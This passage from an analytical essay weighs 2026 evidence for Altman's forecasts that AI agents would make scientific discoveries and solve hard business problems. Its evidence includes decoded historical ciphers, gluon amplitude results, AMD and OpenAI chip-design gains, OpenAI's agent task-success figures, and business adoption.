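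Whoever ran the program in 1997 presumably knew how it worked, but that knowledge had been lost, so recovering it counts as a discovery here. The model found the answer to a question that an employee chose. This is very close to what Altman predicted, including the "small ways".

### Reading old ciphers

People outside the AI companies made similar finds with models anyone could pay for. Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter from 1809. Napoleon's stepson Eugène, viceroy of Italy, had sent the letter across the Adriatic to Marshal Marmont, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. The image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French Army journal. The model had to both transcribe the marks and break the code, which different specialists normally do, according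 to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). In six hours, it produced a text describing the positions of French and allied troops.

Church spent some evenings going over the solution, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Church had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Tomokiyo said AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. The rest are hard because there is too little related material to work from.

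The usual check on a decipherment is whether one key turns the whole message into sensible text. Church told Live Science that a wrong key had "essentially zero chance" of doing so, which is a fair argument if the message is long enough. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the necessary length as U = H/D, where H is the number of bits needed to specify the key and D is the number of bits of redundancy in each letter of the language. For a cipher that always replaces each letter of English with the same other letter, H is about 88 and D about 3.2, so about 28 letters are enough. The 1809 cipher is more complicated and needs more text, but two dozen lines are probably plenty.

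A claimed solution to a shorter cipher is disputed. In 1653 the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart printed the Cyphral Distich, two lines of 32 numbers each, which appeared for centuries to have no solution. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes giving it to Anthropic's model as an open task. After 44 minutes without human help, the model linked the 32 numbers in each line to 32 petitions printed just before them. Jaff wrote that it "appears to have actually solved it". In the comments on *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026), one reader linked to a claimed refutation. Another quoted an unsourced Wikipedia passage which disputes that the cipher follows the 32nd petition in the original book. If the passage is right, the solution loses its main clue. It seems best to leave this case out of the count, because the puzzle has only 64 numbers and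 a solver who can also choose which text they refer to has a lot of freedom to make a solution fit.

The dozens of solutions from autumn 2026 probably vary in quality. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) raises the question of how reliable they all are. But Altman's forecast needs only a few good cases to be correct, and the 1809 letter is one.

Other historical work used AI without an agent. In June, researchers in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a Herculaneum scroll, a treatise on ethics. The Straits Times reports that at Notre Dame in Paris, a system for transcribing 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records reads 88% to 94% of characters correctly. These projects produce new knowledge about the past, but specialists designed them for particular documents and directed the work.

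### Claims about nature

OpenAI's claims for the other sciences were modest in January, when it published *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026). The paper described models that read shift logs at physics laboratories, coordinated software in chemistry and searched genetic databases. It said theoretical physicists could expect help when they got stuck on a calculation, and sometimes an insight such as a missing condition or a cleaner formulation.

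A more substantial result in physics followed in February. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate what happens when gluons collide. They had generally assumed that one family of amplitudes, in which one gluon spins the opposite way from all the others, was zero in the simplest approximation. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found an exception when the particles' momenta line up in a special way. The team had worked out very long expressions by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the team checked it against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones.

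The physicists chose the question and worked out the early cases, and two of the five authors worked at OpenAI. The special alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime unlike our own, so no collider can test it directly. The finding is a new result in physics, but it was checked by calculation, so it resembles the year's mathematics more than a laboratory discovery.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make proteins with the machinery from broken-open cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of reaction mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. OpenAI reported in February 2026, in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, that after six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures the cost was 40% below the previous best. People still handled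 the reagents and improved the protocols. The result covers a single test protein, both companies had an interest in the outcome, and at least some of the work probably took place in 2025. With those reservations, this is the sort of limited case Altman described.

Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that automates more of the research cycle. It combines Eve, a laboratory robot originally designed for drug discovery, with large language models and automated reasoning. The system can identify questions about the biology of brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), a news article from the university, reports that it made new discoveries with minimal human intervention. If so, it meets much of the strong reading, though in one well-studied organism that grows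 quickly and costs little to test.

An earlier robot had already done this. *The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) reported that a robot called Adam had formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and that the researchers had confirmed its conclusions by hand. Adam predated large language models by about a decade, so an autonomous discovery about yeast is weaker evidence for a change in 2026 than it sounds.

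Some agents analyse existing data instead of running experiments. OpenScientist, whose code is openly available, takes a question from a scientist, reads the literature, proposes hypotheses and runs the analysis. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had experts judge it on five biomedical cases. In one, it used blood proteins to build a model that predicted survival in patients whose data it had not seen, which is good evidence for the model. In another, it proposed a mechanism linking tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, to changes in acidity in the compartments where cells break down waste. That mechanism still needs to be tested in a laboratory.

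Anthropic made the largest claim, announcing on 23 September that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports the announcement and sets out an objection to treating AI as the discoverer. On this view, new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing set of tools, and an AI system is one of those tools, like a microscope. The comparison works for deciding who gets credit, but less well for judging Altman's forecast, because a microscope doesn't propose which gene to look at and Altman said only that agents would "help us".

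### Was it new?

In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist produced a hypothesis that was already partly in print. The system uses several agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and it suggested that the DNA borrows tails from a variety of viruses that infect bacteria. The Imperial team had reached the same conclusion over years of experiments and had not yet published it. But the title of a paper the team published in 2023 already said that this DNA "steals" viral tails, so the system had to take a smaller step than early reports suggested.

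Kosmos, a later system from Edison Scientific, can work for up to 12 hours on a dataset and the related literature. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate, according to Mitchener and colleagues in *Kosmos* (2025). About one statement in five was therefore wrong or unsupported, so a laboratory that followed every lead would waste a good deal of time.

Nature's *発見を導く経路*, which introduces two papers on laboratory assistants made of several agents, identifies how much a researcher can read and absorb as an important limit on discovery. A report by MIT and Google argues that AI has made hypotheses easy to produce and that experiments now hold research back, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Both can be true, because agents that ease the first limit leave researchers with more ideas to test.

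### Exam scores and an older drug

High scores on science exams are weak evidence of discovery. GPQA is a test of graduate-level questions, written by experts to be hard to answer by searching the web. Other experts got 65% of them right, and GPT-4 got 39%. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, according to OpenAI. But the question writers already knew the answers, so answering correctly added nothing to science. The scores are better evidence that such models could do useful work on open questions than that they had already done so.

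Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find the drug rentosertib as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. But the company announced the molecule as its candidate in February 2021, more than five years ago and well before today's agents. The researchers who found it used specialised models.

After safety tests, the drug was given to patients in a 12-week trial with 71 participants. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported that the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The groups were small, so only a larger trial can show how well the drug works.

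### Handing a disease to a model

At the Snowflake conference, Altman imagined a biotech company asking a model for help with a disease. The closest published case is from 2025, when FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, gave its Robin system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, suggested drugs to try and analysed the results, while people carried out the experiments. It settled on ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues reported in *Robin* (2025) that the drug worked in cells in a dish, but this does not show whether it would help a patient.

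None of the 2026 cases above gets from a disease to a treatment, and one year was never likely to be enough. OpenAI puts the average time from identifying a drug's target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, Altman said in a podcast interview on 6 December 2026 that AI might fit 100 to 1,000 years of scientific progress into one year, but that a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval.

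## Did agents solve hard business problems, and did companies adopt them quickly?

Agents helped solve some hard engineering problems for companies in 2026, although most of the evidence comes from the companies that built or used the agents. Altman said that the AI industry's revenue grew very fast, but that businesses changed how they work more slowly than he had expected.

Altman's cautious forecast was that agents would solve some "non-trivial" business problems, and a named problem with a measured improvement is enough to confirm it. His bolder forecast was that models would do what teams of people couldn't do on their own. Testing that requires a comparison with what good people had already achieved, or would have achieved in the same time, because a model can easily improve a design that nobody had worked on very hard.

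### AMD's processors

At the Snowflake conference, Altman imagined a chip company asking a model for a better chip than it could get otherwise. Something close to this happened at AMD, which designs GPUs, the kind of processor that trains and runs AI. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which covers its work with AMD. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's models improved important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14%.

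The 14% refers to a combined measure of power (how much electricity a circuit uses), performance (how fast it works) and area (how much silicon it takes up). Engineers can usually improve one of these by making another worse, so an overall gain is harder to get than a gain in speed alone. The models rewrote code that specifies what a circuit computes and how data moves through it. They then used design software from Synopsys to check that the circuit behaved as before and to estimate the effect on power, performance and area.

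AlphaEvolve, which saved Google some of its computing capacity, also depended on automatic scoring of every attempt. Chip designers already had software that could score attempts, which is probably one reason chip design was among the first business problems where agents did well. Most companies have no software that can do this for their hardest problems.

AMD's engineers had already spent years refining these designs, according to 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026). AMD put some of the changes into a chip design that it recently sent for manufacture, and others into the production files for later products. It also confirmed a single-digit percentage improvement in an important block of its next flagship CPU, a computer's main processor. AMD's decision to use the changes is better evidence than anything either company said about them, because a mistake in a manufactured chip is very expensive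 to fix.

OpenAI estimated that the work achieved about a year's normal progress in less than five months. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, qualified this with "allegedly", which seems right for an estimate of what engineers would otherwise have done. Even if the estimate is accurate, it counts against Altman's bolder forecast, since it implies that AMD's own engineers would have reached the same point in about a year. It fits his chip example better, because a chip has a deadline and AMD presumably sent off a better design than it would otherwise have had by then.

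The gain for a whole processor is also likely to be smaller than the headline 14%, which is the best result for any block. The figure doesn't mean that the GPU runs 14% faster, and 快科技 notes that OpenAI did not break it down into power, speed and area. AMD has not said which products will contain the changes. Reviewers will be able to measure those products when they go on sale, but they won't have a version without the changes for comparison.

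Neither company is a neutral source. As part of a supply agreement, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares on agreed terms, according to I-Connect007. OpenAI therefore gains if investors think well of AMD's next chips, and it also has its own models to sell.

### OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI used its models in the same way on Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom to run trained AI models. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes cut the area of the basic circuit elements by about 13% in the chip's vector unit, which does arithmetic on lists of numbers, and by about 10% in its matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder shrank by about the same amount and ran at the same speed. 凤凰网 reports that engineers confirmed the improvements by testing the finished chip.

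These figures are more specific than AMD's, but some of the work, perhaps most of it, took place before 2026. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, before Altman made his forecast. It unveiled the chip on 24 June 2026 and said that going from design to production had taken nine months. When Altman mentioned a chip company, he probably knew that his own engineers were already trying something similar.

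It is also hard to tell how much the models contributed to the schedule. When the chip appeared, Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* said it was unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively, though they had acknowledged using it for parts of the work. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis took the short, nine-month schedule as proof that AI was speeding up chip design, but they also credited heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and an excellent team, any of which could explain much of the speed. The savings in individual circuits are better evidence than the schedule because OpenAI can trace them to particular edits.

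OpenAI also tested its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small, publicly available processor designs. Across 9,881 scored runs, GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest model, had the best average score for improving both designs. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release only that September. The models did even better when they designed a processor from a written description, but OpenAI warned against reading too much into this. The models could leave out features that a real product may need, such as performance counters, and a processor with fewer features is easier to make fast.

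### The automated research intern

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how agents perform in its own research, which is one of its hardest business problems. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

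By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up the hours that all its agents ran and dividing by eight, so an agent that runs all night without making progress adds more to the total than one that solves a problem in ten minutes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread the figure as more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly says that it measures running time, not productivity. The figure had reached 5.7 by October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

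Some smaller observations in the September report are more informative. Several teams had held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main internal channel for technical help also declined, and as far as OpenAI knew, the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. So agents seem to have taken over a good deal of troubleshooting from people. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments each, but they had more computing power than in 2025, so agents can't be the only cause.

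On 18 November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention.

| Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Period in 2026 | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
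| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

The hours in the table are estimates of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. The percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents. The success rate would rise if people learned over the summer which jobs agents were good at, even if the agents stayed the same, and it could also have fallen if people assigned more ambitious tasks.

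The success rates are also estimates. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether sessions succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for the November comparison.

A task that an agent doesn't complete unaided may still succeed with help. According to the summary of Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents failed 75% of the tasks in model-serving code, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

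Agents that fail more than half the time can still save time. If a task would take a person three hours and a failed attempt is worthless, an agent with a 46% success rate saves 83 minutes on average, minus the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. At March's 23% success rate, it would have saved 41 minutes before subtracting that time. This may be why the use of agents grew so quickly in the autumn, although they still failed often. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

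These percentages are little help in judging Altman's bolder forecast, because they cover tasks that OpenAI's staff could have done themselves in an afternoon or a day. High-level planning, where a researcher decides what is worth trying, made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

The interviews in the November report, as summarized by The Rundown AI, describe something closer to what Altman predicted. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", meaning plausible but poor output. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Improving a leading model is a non-trivial business problem, so this would satisfy the cautious forecast. The evidence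 would be more convincing if OpenAI had described the insights, because outsiders can't judge how much Codex contributed.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that staff find the agents useful despite the complaints.

Anthropic has reported similar evidence, and an outside group has examined some of it. The company estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. One weakness of the estimate is that Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it.

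METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. This is the best evidence from outside the AI companies that agents sped up a business's hardest work, but it has two large gaps. METR had no similar company without agents to compare Anthropic with, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

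On this evidence, mainly AMD's, the cautious forecast about business came true. The bolder forecast remains unproven, since even OpenAI describes its best case as faster progress, not as something people couldn't have done. All of these examples come from companies that make AI or the chips it runs on. These companies have unusually good engineers and can check much of the work automatically, so a bank or hospital using the same agents might benefit much less.

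### How far companies adopted AI

OpenAI's count of 3 million paying business users in June 2025 is a poor guide to adoption. Some of those users may hardly have used the product, and the count leaves out people who used competitors' products. It also treats an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email the same as one who gives an agent a week's work, so the number who depended on agents must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

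Altman's own description at the time was more cautious than one might expect from the number. Constellation Research reported that he had heard of companies building agents to automate most of their customer support and sales, but he said businesses were still concentrating on short, repetitive tasks. He also saw "a lot of hesitancy", because companies always had a reason to wait for the next model.

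By October 2026 OpenAI's research organisation had gone far beyond that. More than two thirds of its researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Few other businesses are likely to use agents this heavily, because OpenAI's researchers build the underlying models and don't pay list price.

### Fast revenue and slow habits

By August 2026 Altman thought he had overestimated how quickly AI would change the world. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra, published in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), he recalled expecting GPT-4 to upend the software industry soon after its release in 2023. It didn't, he said, because the economy has a lot of inertia. People kept buying from the same companies and wanted to keep using their tools in familiar ways. He was partly glad, because this would make the transition smoother.

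Altman said he himself still clicked through his email, copied text between messaging apps and kept to-do lists, although Codex could do much of it faster. He blamed this mainly on the products and compared them to smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had put it together in a way that changed people's habits. This explanation is convenient for someone who sells AI, because it implies that a better product will solve the problem. It leaves out other reasons a company might hesitate, such as an agent failing on half its tasks.

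A month earlier, on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, he had described the opposite surprise. In early 2025, OpenAI was ordering huge amounts of computing power and worried that revenue would not keep up, so it also went into consumer apps and media as a kind of insurance. He said this sounded absurd in hindsight because the industry's revenue had grown so steeply, and he agreed that OpenAI had underestimated demand. In *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙 adds that the growth exceeded everyone's expectations, but the claim in the accompanying transcript is weaker.

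The two remarks are compatible, partly because Altman was comparing the present with different expectations. In July he compared it with OpenAI's fear in 2025 that customers would not spend enough, and in August with his own belief in 2023 that whole industries would soon change hands.

Revenue depends on how much each customer spends as well as on the number of customers. Suppose 25 companies out of 100 use AI and each spends $1,000 a month, for a total of $25,000. If five of them start giving long jobs to agents and spend $20,000 each, the monthly total rises to $120,000, while the share of companies using AI stays at 25%.

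Agent use is uneven inside OpenAI. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If other companies differ from one another as much as OpenAI's researchers do, a few companies that use agents heavily could account for most of the industry's growth, even if most companies had barely changed how they work.
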